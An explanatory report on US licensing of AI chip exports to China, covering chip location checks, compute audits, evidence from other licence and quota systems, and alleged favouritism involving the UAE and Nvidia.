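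In a delay-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Johor that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Slowing the reply only makes the chip look farther away, but someone who takes control of the server can falsify the measurement. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

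This works only if the chip is switched on and connected, so the H200s stored in Hong Kong couldn't have responded. An inspector could have counted them, but inspectors can be fooled. US prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with fake serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment runs.

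Customer checks involve tracing a buyer's owners and comparing their names with US restriction lists. They work best when a company's corporate records contain something suspicious, and many military suppliers' records don't. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the PLA reported no state ownership. Checking DeepSeek's owners wouldn't have revealed that the PLA would later adopt its models.

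Neither method for checking use involves inspecting the computing work itself. Comparing a customer's computing use with its business can expose a small biology laboratory that rents an enormous cluster, but it helps little with a company as large as ByteDance.

The audits would measure how much computing a cloud company supplied to each customer:

$$C = F \times u \times t \times N$$

The total number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in actual use and the running time. Suppose a Chinese company rents 333 B200s, the most it can rent at one site without the supplier needing a licence under the November 2026 rule. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would perform about 7.8 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. Ansari notes that European law presumes a model to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.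 The company would pass that threshold in about 13 months, and only an audit of the running total would reveal it.

An audit of quantity still can't show whether chips are running a chatbot or a targeting system. Software can do a little better by recognising patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 jobs that aren't, so most of its flags would be wrong. The classifiers also don't distinguish civilian training from military training.

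Counters built into the chip could measure computing more reliably, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be widely adopted. None of these methods would help much against projects that need very little computing power, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that these may include some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

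### What a causal test would need

To find out whether the choice of recipient changes how chips are used, a researcher would need applicants that were similar before the decision. Some would have to receive chips and others not, and the researcher would follow both groups for long enough to see what they did. The simplest estimate compares the changes in the two groups:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{A,1} - Y_{A,0}) - (Y_{R,1} - Y_{R,0})$$

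*Y* is the outcome, such as the chip-hours spent training frontier models. *A* stands for approved companies and *R* for refused ones, while 0 marks the period before the decision and 1 the period after. Suppose the approved companies' training grows from 10 million chip-hours to 25 million, and the refused companies' grows from 10 million to 19 million. The approved companies added 15 million chip-hours, but they would probably have added 9 million without approval, as the refused companies did, so the estimated effect of approval is 6 million.

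The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Officials don't choose recipients at random. If they approve companies that they expect to be harmless, those companies will look harmless afterwards even if the chips made no difference. A lottery among qualified applicants would solve this. Without one, researchers could look for companies that didn't get chips for reasons unrelated to their plans. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to stop shipping H200s may have created some, because it cut off buyers that were still waiting for China's permission. But Chinese officials had chosen which companies to approve first, so those still waiting may already have differed from those approved.

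The researcher would also have to measure deliveries rather than approvals, because approved chips may not arrive. There are only about ten large buyers, so one unusual company could determine the result. A refused company might also rent the same computing power abroad, and the measured effect would then be smaller because the refusal had in fact changed little.

Open models make it harder to measure the effect of an approval by comparing approved and refused companies. If an approved company trains a better model and publishes the weights, refused companies can use it too. The two groups may then look alike even though the approval greatly changed what everyone could do. A researcher would have to trace the model beyond the companies that applied, including into military tenders.

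WireScreen's researchers found failed tenders and supply shortages in PLA procurement after the controls began, which suggests that the controls made chips harder for the PLA to get. But they studied buyers that the US government wanted to keep from getting any chips, so their findings can't show what would have changed if BIS had approved Alibaba's full request and refused Tencent's.

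## What other licence and quota systems show

Economists have tested the effects of allocation in markets that have more buyers than the AI chip market and results that are easier to measure. They have good evidence that favouritism shifts profits and changes who gets permission. It can also leave licences with less productive firms, and in one experiment applicants paid to avoid a safety check. But none of these studies followed recipients long enough to learn whether choosing different recipients would have changed how people used the goods, which is the main uncertainty with chips.

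### Cheap oil and who profited from it

From 1997 to early 2003, the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, then under sanctions, export oil to pay for humanitarian supplies. Iraq chose the buyers and set the price, subject to UN approval. Buyers paid into an escrow account, and most of the money went on food and medicine under UN supervision. According to The Economist, the proceeds came to $64 billion in 2000 dollars.

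This gave the Iraqi government a reason to underprice its oil. It couldn't spend the money in the account as it liked, so it gained little from a high price. If it sold a barrel worth $20 for $19, the buyer gained $1 and could secretly hand some of it back. On a tanker carrying 2 million barrels, the two sides would have $2 million to share.

Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, estimated the discount by comparing Iraqi oil with close substitutes before and during the programme:

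$$\text{underpricing} = (P_S - P_I)_{\text{during}} - (P_S - P_I)_{\text{before}}$$

*P<sub>S</sub>* is the price of the substitutes and *P<sub>I</sub>* is the price of Iraqi oil. Subtracting the earlier price gap accounts for lasting differences in quality. The method would be inaccurate if Iraqi oil had lost value for some other reason, but they found little sign that changes in supply or demand explained the discount.

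The working-paper version of Hsieh and Moretti (2005) puts the total rent at $5 billion and the bribes Iraq collected at $0.7 billion to $2 billion. The published version's central estimate is $1.3 billion in bribes, or 2% of oil revenues. That is more than five times the $230 million to $240 million that The Economist attributes to American intelligence officials.

The price data are much better evidence of the rent than of the bribes. Hsieh and Moretti didn't observe the payments, so their estimate of the bribes depends on what share of the rent Iraq collected. The working paper's figures imply a share of 14% to 40%, which would leave most of it with the buyers and any middlemen.

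The choice of buyers fits the bribery explanation. Small traders were much more likely to get contracts when the discount was largest, according to a newspaper column on the study reposted by Emirates Economist (2005). Major oil companies are probably less willing to pay kickbacks. Over the whole programme, though, small and large companies shared the extra profit almost equally.

Some buyers may have received contracts in return for political support. *Oil for What?* (2005) shows that countries with seats on the UN Security Council received more contracts, but says there may never be proof that Iraq was trading oil for votes.

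There is little sign that Iraq underpriced its oil after 2001. By then, the price depended on the world price after the oil was loaded onto the tanker, which made it much harder for Iraq to offer a discount. Without the discount, buyers had far less money for bribes.

The study supports a link between the choice of recipient and profit, but it provides little evidence about use. The choice probably didn't affect use much, because a trader without a refinery could sell the oil to a company that had one. The harm came from money that buyers secretly returned to the Iraqi government, which could spend it outside the UN's limits. Bribery can therefore harm outsiders even when it doesn't change where the goods end up.

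A researcher could make a similar estimate for chips by comparing the price an approved buyer pays with the price on China's unofficial market. On the prices used earlier, Chinese approval to import 10,000 H200s could save a company up to $750 million. If the company paid 14% to 40% of that as a bribe, the bribe would be $105 million to $300 million. These figures show how tempting a bribe could be, but they aren't evidence that anyone has paid one. The estimate is rougher than the one for oil because the unofficial price partly reflects the risk of smuggling and the buyer may get no warranty.

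### Political donations and tariff exemptions

In 2018, the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, which eventually covered about $550 billion of imports a year. Companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office was supposed to favour products with no substitute from outside China, products whose tariffs would significantly harm American interests, and products that weren't strategically important to China.

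*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether political donations also affected which applications were approved. Companies filed 52,747 applications. The main sample has 7,015 of these, all from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries, and the office approved 1,022, or 14.6%. The donations date from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone could have known about the exemptions.

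Fotak and colleagues used a probit model, which estimates how various factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

$$\Pr(\text{approved}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_R R + \beta_D D + \beta_L L + \dots)$$

*R* and *D* are donations to Republicans and Democrats, and *L* is lobbying spending, all relative to the company's assets. Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The remaining terms control for the company's size, its industry, the type of product and, in some versions, the official criteria.

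The next table shows the estimated effect of raising each kind of spending by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between applications. The dollar amounts are for a company with $10 billion in assets.

| Spending | Increase | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | About $60,000 | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | About $17,500 | −3.40 percentage points |
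| Lobbying | About $103,000 | +2.15 percentage points |

These effects are large for such small sums, given that the average chance of approval was 14.6%. Fotak and colleagues also found that an approval raised the company's share price by about 0.55% over five days, worth about $51 million to the median company.

The most revealing result is the penalty for donating to Democrats, which political retaliation seems to explain better than a lack of information does. Lobbying might help because it gives officials useful information about a product, but a past donation to the other party doesn't make an application less informative.

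Political spending added an estimated 94 approvals to the 928 that the office would otherwise have granted. That figure is net of companies that lost an exemption because of their donations, so politics must have changed more than 94 decisions.

Companies that favour Republicans in their donations may differ from others in ways that also affect their applications. Fotak and colleagues checked several possibilities by leaving out Republican states and industries that donate heavily to Republicans, and by allowing for the number of jobs at each company. The results for donations held up, but in several tests the effect of lobbying became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

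The paper's conclusion that strategic importance was the biggest influence on decisions also looks doubtful. The paper estimates that products strategically important to China were 67 percentage points less likely to get an exemption, and says such applications were "virtually never approved". Yet its own averages show that these products made up 62% of approved applications and only 35% of rejected ones. This discrepancy matters less for the donation results, which are similar when the model leaves out the official criteria.

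As the researchers acknowledge in a brief for the Cato Institute, the findings also come from a single administration, so they don't show that every government would use its discretion the same way.

The Commerce Department, which grants chip licences, ran a separate exemption process for tariffs on steel and aluminium. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of its exemption requests and found no relationship between approval and either donations or lobbying. They credit the department's greater openness, as it published the requests and invited comments, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Another possible reason is that Commerce approved almost 89% of the requests in the sample, so political connections could make less difference.

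The same administration ran one process with signs of favouritism and another without, so procedures and scarcity seem to affect how much favouritism occurs. Chip licensing has some features of both processes. Several departments can review an application, which should make it harder for one official to do a favour. But applications are normally confidential, so competitors can't object to them.

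A chip licence can also be a more valuable favour than a tariff exemption, because it covers only the parties it names and a company gains more from a licence if its rivals don't have one. A tariff exemption covered every company that imported the product, so a company that lobbied for one might also be helping its competitors.

The researchers' method would be hard to apply to chip buyers because the exporter normally files the application. Nvidia's donations are the same whether it wants to sell to Tencent or Alibaba, so they can't explain why one got a larger share of its request than the other. A researcher would need to know about each buyer's own connections.

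The tariff study supports the links between favouritism and who gets relief, and between relief and profit. It doesn't cover what companies did with the imports.

### Export quotas that went to less productive firms

Until 2005, the United States, the European Union and Canada limited imports of many kinds of clothing and textiles from China. The Chinese government divided the quotas among its exporters. It was supposed to reward firms that had used their quotas successfully the year before, but in the 1980s it also gave quotas to firms whose managers had ties to the army, in return for political support. Firms could not legally trade their quotas, although some apparently did.

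The ban on trading makes this a useful test, because free resale would have tended to move the quotas to the most productive firms anyway.

Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, studied what happened when the last quotas ended on 1 January 2005. They used Chinese customs records for 359 product categories that faced a quota in one or two of the three markets. Men's cotton pyjamas, for example, had a quota in the United States and Canada but none in the European Union. A change in Chinese factories would affect pyjamas for every market, so the difference between the markets should show the effect of the quotas.

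They compared the results with a model in which the government had auctioned the quotas. The most productive firms could have bid the most, so they would already have held the licences when the quotas ended.

| When the quotas ended | Prediction if the best firms held the licences | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest existing exporters | Gain on other existing exporters | Lost the most market share |
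| New exporters' prices | Higher than existing exporters' | About 23% lower |
| Main cause of lower prices | Existing exporters cut their prices | Firms entering and leaving, 68% of the fall after adjusting for quality |

On average, firms that already exported a product to the same market lost 12.2 percentage points of market share, relative to the same products without quotas. State-owned firms as a group lost 14.7 points to private firms. No similar shift had occurred the year before. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the licences had been keeping more productive firms out.

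To estimate the cost, they first multiplied the change in each group's market share by its average productivity. This gave a gain of about 21%. They then used a model to work out how much came from correcting the allocation and how much from removing the limit on exports. Average productivity in the model was 1.51 when political connections largely determined who got licences, 3.43 with an auction and 4.21 with no quotas at all. The share of the gain that came from correcting the allocation was therefore

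$$\frac{3.43 - 1.51}{4.21 - 1.51} \approx 71\%$$

Auctioning the quotas would therefore have achieved about 15 percentage points of the 21% productivity gain, even if exports had stayed limited. Removing the limit itself accounted for only 29% of the gain.

The shift to private firms is well documented, but the 71% is much less certain. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't know how officials had chosen firms, so they gave each firm in their model a level of political connection. They then adjusted how closely connections matched productivity until newcomers contributed as much to the fall in prices as they did in the data. They also inferred productivity from prices and ownership because they couldn't measure it for individual exporters of each product.

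Illegal subcontracting could make the newcomers look more important than they were. A productive factory might have spent years making pyjamas for a firm with a quota, and first appeared in the customs records when the quota ended. But even if the study overstates the newcomers' role by a factor of three, correcting the allocation would still account for more than half the productivity gain in the model, although the total gain would be much smaller.

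The study is good evidence that the choice of recipient can affect economic output when the rules block resale. The case-by-case chip licences for China could similarly reduce output if Alibaba, which got fewer chips than Didi, would have used them more productively.

But productivity is a poor guide to who should get chips. Pyjamas are equally harmless whoever makes them, so giving a quota to a less productive firm is usually a waste. With chips, officials might have good reason to refuse a very productive AI company if its work could seriously harm others. In the earlier example, ranking buyers only by what the chips were worth to them would put C, the military-linked buyer, ahead of A, the online shop.

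Even in China's textile trade, officials may have had other aims, such as spreading jobs between regions. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that the losses they measured may have come from pursuing those aims. With chips, governments deliberately give up some output for safety, and the textile study can't show whether the safety is worth it.

### Bribes that get round a safety test

A driving licence is closer to a chip licence in this respect, because its main purpose is to keep a dangerous thing away from people who would harm others with it. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2007) studied how well the licensing system worked in Delhi in an experiment with people who wanted a licence.

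The researchers randomly assigned 822 licence applicants to three groups: a bonus group, which was offered money for getting a licence quickly, a lesson group, which got free driving lessons, and a comparison group, which got neither. After people got their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise driving test, according to the World Bank's *Does corruption produce unsafe drivers?*. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are unlikely to come from one group having worse drivers or richer applicants to begin with.

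People in the bonus group got licences 40% faster and at a 20% higher rate. They were also more likely to make illegal payments and to get a licence without knowing how to drive. The bureaucracy responded to people in a hurry, but partly by licensing people it should have failed.

All the illegal payments went through agents, private intermediaries who help people get licences. The researchers also investigated the agents and found that they could bypass procedures such as the driving test. An earlier version of the study, *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (2006), reports that officials failed many applicants regardless of how well they drove, and that agents charged good and bad drivers similar prices. Good drivers therefore had a reason to pay too.

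The flat price is what makes this so damaging. Suppose that 40% of applicants can't drive and an honest test would catch them all. If agents get half the licences for their clients without a test, and their clients are typical applicants, the share of licence holders who can't drive is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$$

If every licence came through an agent, the share would be 40%, the same as if the government had licensed every applicant. Applicants would have paid for a licensing system that did not improve safety.

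Jehiel and colleagues proved that bids and questionnaires can't separate dangerous buyers from harmless ones. Delhi's officials had another source of information, a driving test that could have separated dangerous drivers from safe ones, but bribery removed it.

The experiment has some limits. The researchers randomly assigned a reward for getting a licence quickly, not a bribe, and people in a hurry may also have spent less time learning to drive. The surprise test measured skill, not accidents, and some people with a licence may rarely drive. Officials may also have taken some notice of skill, because people who got lessons were more likely to obtain a licence than the comparison group, but the lessons may just have encouraged people to keep trying.

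Of the four, it is still the best evidence that corruption can defeat the safety purpose of a licence, because Bertrand and colleagues measured the ability that officials were supposed to check.

With chips, the harm bribery can do depends on whether officials make useful checks. A corrupt testing laboratory might let chips that are too powerful go to China, but even an honest one wouldn't reveal a dangerous buyer. If officials mostly accept what applicants tell them, bribery has little to undermine. It could do more damage where checks are useful, such as data centre inspections or investigations of a company's owners, so a government that adds these checks also has to protect the people doing them from bribery.

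### How chips change the comparison

The Delhi researchers could compare hundreds of people, while only about ten companies buy most of the chips licensed for China. If the US government held a lottery among ten similar companies and gave chips to five, a researcher could compare each winner's growth in frontier training with each loser's, making 25 pairs. A simple test of whether winners grew more would meet the usual 5% standard only if the winner was ahead in at least 21 of those pairs, so it could easily miss a smaller or less consistent effect.

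Chips also lose value quickly, which gives their buyers a reason to hurry much like the bonus in Delhi. If a batch worth *V* loses a fraction *d* of its value each year, waiting *t* years costs

$$V\left(1 - (1-d)^t\right)$$

Suppose 10,000 chips are worth $300 million and lose 30% of their value a year. A six-month delay would cost the buyer about $49 million. The buyer might pay part of that to someone who could speed up the application, even if it expected to get the licence anyway. In Delhi, driving licence applicants who paid for speed often skipped the driving test as well.

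Rapid ageing limits how long a bad allocation of chips lasts. China's exporters could hold misallocated quotas year after year, but at the same rate of decline, a batch of chips would be worth less than a quarter of its original value after four years. The effects of using the chips can last longer, because a company could train a model in the first year and keep using it, or publish it for others to use, long after the chips are obsolete.

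Remote rental makes the textile results harder to apply to chips. A Chinese exporter could not legally sell its quota to a better firm, but a company with licensed chips may be allowed to rent them out. If it is, the licence works more like an Iraqi oil contract, and choosing the wrong recipient should waste less computing power.

The biggest difference between licensing drivers and licensing AI compute is that the harm from compute is harder to see. A driving examiner can quickly tell whether someone can drive by watching them. A researcher who made a surprise visit to a data centre might see an engineer fine-tuning an ordinary language model and have no way of knowing who would use it next.

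## Favouritism in granting licences

A corrupt official doesn't always send chips to a worse user. The economists Banerjee, Hanna and Mullainathan, in *Corruption* (2012), define corruption as an official breaking a rule for private gain, and they judge its effects by the job the official was given. In their framework, an official has fewer "slots", such as hospital beds or licences, than applicants. The damage depends largely on whether the applicants who are able and willing to pay most are also the ones who should get the slots. If they are, selling the slots may still allocate them to the right applicants, although the official keeps the money. If the highest payers are the people the rule exists to keep out, corruption defeats the rule's purpose.

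### What a favour can buy

In the earlier example with three applicants, the chip maker charges 8 for the batch. After paying, A (the online shop) would gain 2 from the chips, B (the frontier developer) would gain 1 and C (the military-linked buyer) would gain 4. Those gains are the most each would pay an official for the licence. If the official sells it to the highest bidder, C wins with a bribe of slightly more than 2. The world then ends up 18 worse off than if A had received the chips, so the damage is far larger than the bribe.

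Suppose the official gives the licence to A because A's owner is a friend, not in return for money. A was the best recipient anyway, so the favour only affects who profits, perhaps at the expense of a rival with the same plans. If the friend owns B instead, the chips go to a use worth 5 less than A's.

A company can also pay for lighter conditions. Suppose B wins a licence honestly, on condition that it adopts security measures that cost it 0.5 and cut its external harm from 4 to 1. B would pay up to 0.5 to have the condition dropped, and outsiders would lose 3. The licence records would list the same company and the same number of chips with or without the condition.

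| What the favour buys | Recipient | External harm | Value minus harm and security costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the best use wins | A | 0 | 10 |
| The licence, for the highest payer | C | 20 | −8 |
| The licence, for a well-connected A | A | 0 | 10 |
| The licence, for a well-connected B | B | 4 | 5 |
| Nothing: B wins and accepts the security condition | B | 1 | 7.5 |
| Removal of B's security condition | B | 4 | 5 |

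Paying for a faster licence does not harm outsiders if officials still do the same checks. In the Delhi experiment, however, people who paid to get one sooner often skipped the driving test.

An exporter such as Nvidia cares less about which customers get licences than about how many do, so it gains most from a favour that changes the policy for all of them. Suppose there are enough chips for everyone, and a donation persuades a government to replace a ban with careful case-by-case review. A and B get chips, and the world is 15 better off. If the review is careless and C gets chips too, the gain falls to 7. A policy can be an improvement or a mistake whether or not it was obtained corruptly, so evidence that a payment influenced a decision doesn't settle whether the decision was dangerous, or vice versa.

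### When the well-connected are also dangerous

If *p<sub>i</sub>* is applicant *i*'s chance of getting the licence and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the external harm it would cause, the expected harm is

$$\sum_i p_i h_i = \bar{h} + n \times \mathrm{Cov}(p, h)$$

Here *n* is the number of applicants and *h̄* is their average harm. The covariance measures how the chance of winning varies with harm. In a lottery the covariance is zero, so the expected harm is the average of 0, 4 and 20, which is 8. If C's money raises its chance to 60% and leaves the others with 20% each, the expected harm rises to 12.8. If A's connections give it a 70% chance, with 20% for B and 10% for C, the expected harm falls to 2.8.

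C has a stronger reason than A to seek a favour because C would fail an honest review. A may expect to get a licence anyway, in which case it would pay only to save time. But an official takes a bigger risk by licensing C, since the scandal would be much worse if the chips turned up in a weapons laboratory. If the official would want more than an extra 2 to take this risk, A's best offer of 2 is more attractive than C's offer of 4. Fear of scandal protects the public less when C applies through a respectable front company, because the official can claim not to have known.

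The harm from favouritism also depends on how well honest officials would choose. If they can't tell A from C, they do no better than a lottery, and an official who favours a friend at A does less harm than they would. But that better result is luck, and companies that see the favouritism will start spending money to win friends in government.

### Emirati investment and the UAE's chips

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed reportedly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He also chairs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the investment company MGX, which both benefited from later US decisions on chips.

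MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token that the issuer promises to redeem for a dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer holds the dollars that customers paid for their tokens and normally keeps the interest. If $2 billion of tokens went unredeemed for a year and the dollars held against them earned 4%, the interest would be $80 million.

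| Date | Event or claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon's vehicle agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | Reported by the press |
| May 2025 | MGX's use of the stablecoin becomes public | Documented |
| May 2025 | The US and the UAE agree on an AI framework | Documented, though the figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from press reports |
| November 2025 | The US licenses up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Documented |
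| July 2026 | G42 joins the list of recipients that need no licence | Documented |
| July 2026 | The US overrides staff warnings about the UAE | Alleged by unnamed sources |
| 2025–2026 | The investment influences chip decisions | Alleged and denied |

A share purchase is harder to interpret than a gift because the buyer gets something in return. The Emirati buyers paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty. If the stake was worth that much, they gave its owners nothing extra, but if it was worth $300 million, they overpaid by $200 million. World Liberty was a young private company without a market price for its shares, so outsiders can't easily tell what the stake was worth.

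In an August 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators asked whether the president's cryptocurrency interests were influencing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They noted that the Emirati investors had reportedly also taken seats on World Liberty's board, and wrote that some of the same entities would now get advanced chips without a licence. The senators didn't describe an agreement to exchange money for chips.

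World Liberty has denied any connection between the investment and chip policy. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he didn't know about the deal and that his sons handled such business. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not personally taken part in any conversations about UAE export policy with World Liberty or the president's family, according to a letter from House members published by the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove. The members asked whether the White House had requested the UAE's new status, and whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had approved it or Commerce had acted alone.

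In its official reasons for the July 2026 decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. BIS also cited Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* adds that Emirati leaders were frustrated because disputes within the administration had held up chips they had been promised. The delays weaken the theory that the investment bought quick access, since 18 months passed between the reported purchase and the list.

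The Saudi company Humain is a rough comparison for G42. In November 2025, the US government authorised the same number of chips for both companies, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This is only weak evidence that the World Liberty stake didn't get G42 a better licence, because the Trump family's business also has property deals in Saudi Arabia. By July 2026, the UAE had an arrangement that Saudi Arabia lacked, which could be due to the investment, the UAE's military support or something else.

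The reported staff warnings are more about the policy's danger than its motive. POLITICO's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that Commerce Department career staff warned of major security risks before the UAE got its new access, and that the administration ignored the warnings. Its unnamed sources are three former officials with knowledge of the staff reports and two other people familiar with the matter. The senators describe the risk as diversion to China.

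Political leaders can lawfully overrule their staff, and they may have reasons that licensing officers don't weigh, such as a military alliance. A warning can even be correct without making approval a mistake. Suppose G42 would put a batch to the same use as A, but there is a probability *r* that the chips reach C. The expected value of approval is then

$$10(1 - r) - 8r = 10 - 18r$$

A warning that raised officials' estimate of *r* from 5% to 25% would lower the value of approval from 9.1 to 5.5. They should then prefer a safer recipient whose use is worth 6, but approval would still be better than leaving the chips unsold. If the administration had a comparison like this and chose G42 anyway, that would be much stronger evidence of favouritism than the dates alone.

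### Nvidia's access to the president

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 3 December 2025 and told reporters they had discussed export controls, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The same day, Huang urged members of the Senate Banking Committee to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder, according to The National (2025). Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. While he was considering the sales, some White House officials had national-security concerns about them.

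Huang gave more details under oath to two House committees on 1 December 2026. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) describes the 253-page transcript. Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. He had spoken to Trump a handful of times in a year, mostly by phone, and generally left the room to take the calls alone. He also routinely removed messages from his phone, but couldn't recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with either man. Any deleted messages might have confirmed or refuted a favour, but their absence isn't evidence of one.

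Huang's access may have affected the government's share of H200 sales. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had described negotiating it down from 50% to 25%. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's China Chip Deal With NVIDIA Faces Scrutiny Over $25 Million Donation*. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by then, so at $30,000 each the reduction would be worth $15 billion if the account is accurate. But the president's reported opening demand for half the sales makes it unclear whether he was doing the company a favour.

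Nvidia's influence on the other terms is also hard to separate from ordinary lobbying. According to Fortune (2025), Huang said American companies should have "the best and the most and first". The January 2026 rule for China gave them all three by excluding Nvidia's newest chips, capping China's share at half of US sales and protecting American orders from delay. Officials might have chosen these conditions on their own, since they are popular and easy to explain, but they were also acceptable to Nvidia. Nvidia's top lawyer has testified that two Chinese buyers sent edits to the planned terms through the company. This testimony is better evidence of influence over the drafting than a meeting with the president.

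### The ballroom donation

In October 2025, Nvidia committed $25 million to Trump's planned White House ballroom and asked to remain anonymous, according to documents described in International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026). The money went through the non-partisan Trust for the National Mall. Nvidia said its support was independent of its business interests. The commitment came about two months after the administration licensed sales of the weaker H20 chip, and five to ten weeks before the H200 announcement.

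Huang testified that the White House had asked for the donation, and he called it an "honor" to give, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). AFP's *Nvidia's Huang said Trump solicited donation for ballroom* reported that Meeks told reporters after the interview that Huang had named Trump as the person who asked. But in the transcript passage that Mollman quotes, Huang said of the request, "I don't know who did, but it wasn't him." Meeks's written statement, published by House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats as *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), attributes the request only to "the administration".

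Meeks also asked Huang about the H200 decision, and Huang replied that it was unrelated to the donation, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). At a public Senate hearing two days later, Senator Raphael Warnock suggested that Trump had helped Huang get his job back in return for the donation. Huang had resigned over his relationships with an Nvidia executive and with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed (the company under investigation for possible chip smuggling), and had returned after Trump intervened. Republic World's *Jensen Huang Denies Trump Helped His Return as Nvidia CEO* reports that he rejected Warnock's suggestion. He insisted that Nvidia had paid for "the United States' ballroom", according to Scripps News' *'You sold out your country'*. This denial concerned his job, so the clearest denial about chip policy is the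 one in the House transcript.

Democratic senators went further than Meeks. Chris Van Hollen described "political corruption" between Trump and Huang in NPR's *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal* (2026). Elizabeth Warren made a similar charge in her opening statement, which Hendrix (2026) published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. They and others have pointed to several more links between the company and the president.

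| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund | Acknowledged | Huang told the Senate "I believe we did", according to Scripps News |
| Huang paid $1 million to dine with Trump at Mar-a-Lago | Alleged and denied | Huang says Trump invited him and he didn't pay, according to Scripps News |
| Trump owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock | Alleged | Warren's opening statement, in Hendrix |
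| Huang and Trump discussed how Trump might profit from Nvidia's gains | Denied | Huang answered "Absolutely not", according to Republic World |
| Trump helped Huang get his job back | Documented | The White House confirmed it to Mollman's magazine, Newsweek |

The reinstatement came almost a year after the H200 decision. It shows that the two men were close by November 2026, but it can't be the reason Trump approved the chips.

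The timing of the donation is also weak evidence. Nvidia got favourable decisions on China in August 2025, when the administration licensed H20 sales, and again in December, January and February. Six of the twelve months to February 2026 (June, July and October to January) were within the two calendar months before one of these decisions, so a donation made for unrelated reasons would have had about an even chance of looking suspicious.

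The donation is more troubling because the White House asked for it, though this may have been closer to pressure than to bribery. A company that depends on licences has reason to fear refusing. In the study of tariff exemptions, companies that had donated to the other party were less likely to win approval. If Nvidia paid only to avoid being punished, the administration took a small part of its profit, and the chips went where they would have gone anyway. If the payment changed Trump's mind about the H200, it let Chinese customers buy chips they might not otherwise have received. The testimony so far doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the donation had any effect.

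Mollman reports that a Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This isn't an independent finding, because the department answers to the president whose conduct is in question. Government papers written before October 2025 would be more useful. If they showed that Trump had already decided to allow the H200, the donation could not have caused the decision.

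### Decisions that went against Nvidia

By May 2026, BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to sell to China. That low share doesn't rule out favouritism, although a government that did whatever Nvidia wanted would have approved more. BIS hadn't necessarily refused the rest, and some requests were far above its apparent ceiling. A favour could also have secured the policy without securing every licence under it. Nvidia still gained from the policy, because it could sell no H200s to China before December 2025.

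The January rule also applied to AMD's MI325X, a competing chip. If Nvidia had bought the rule, it would presumably have preferred one that covered only its own products, although such a rule would have looked absurd. The 25% charge and the exclusion of newer chips also limited how much Nvidia could gain.

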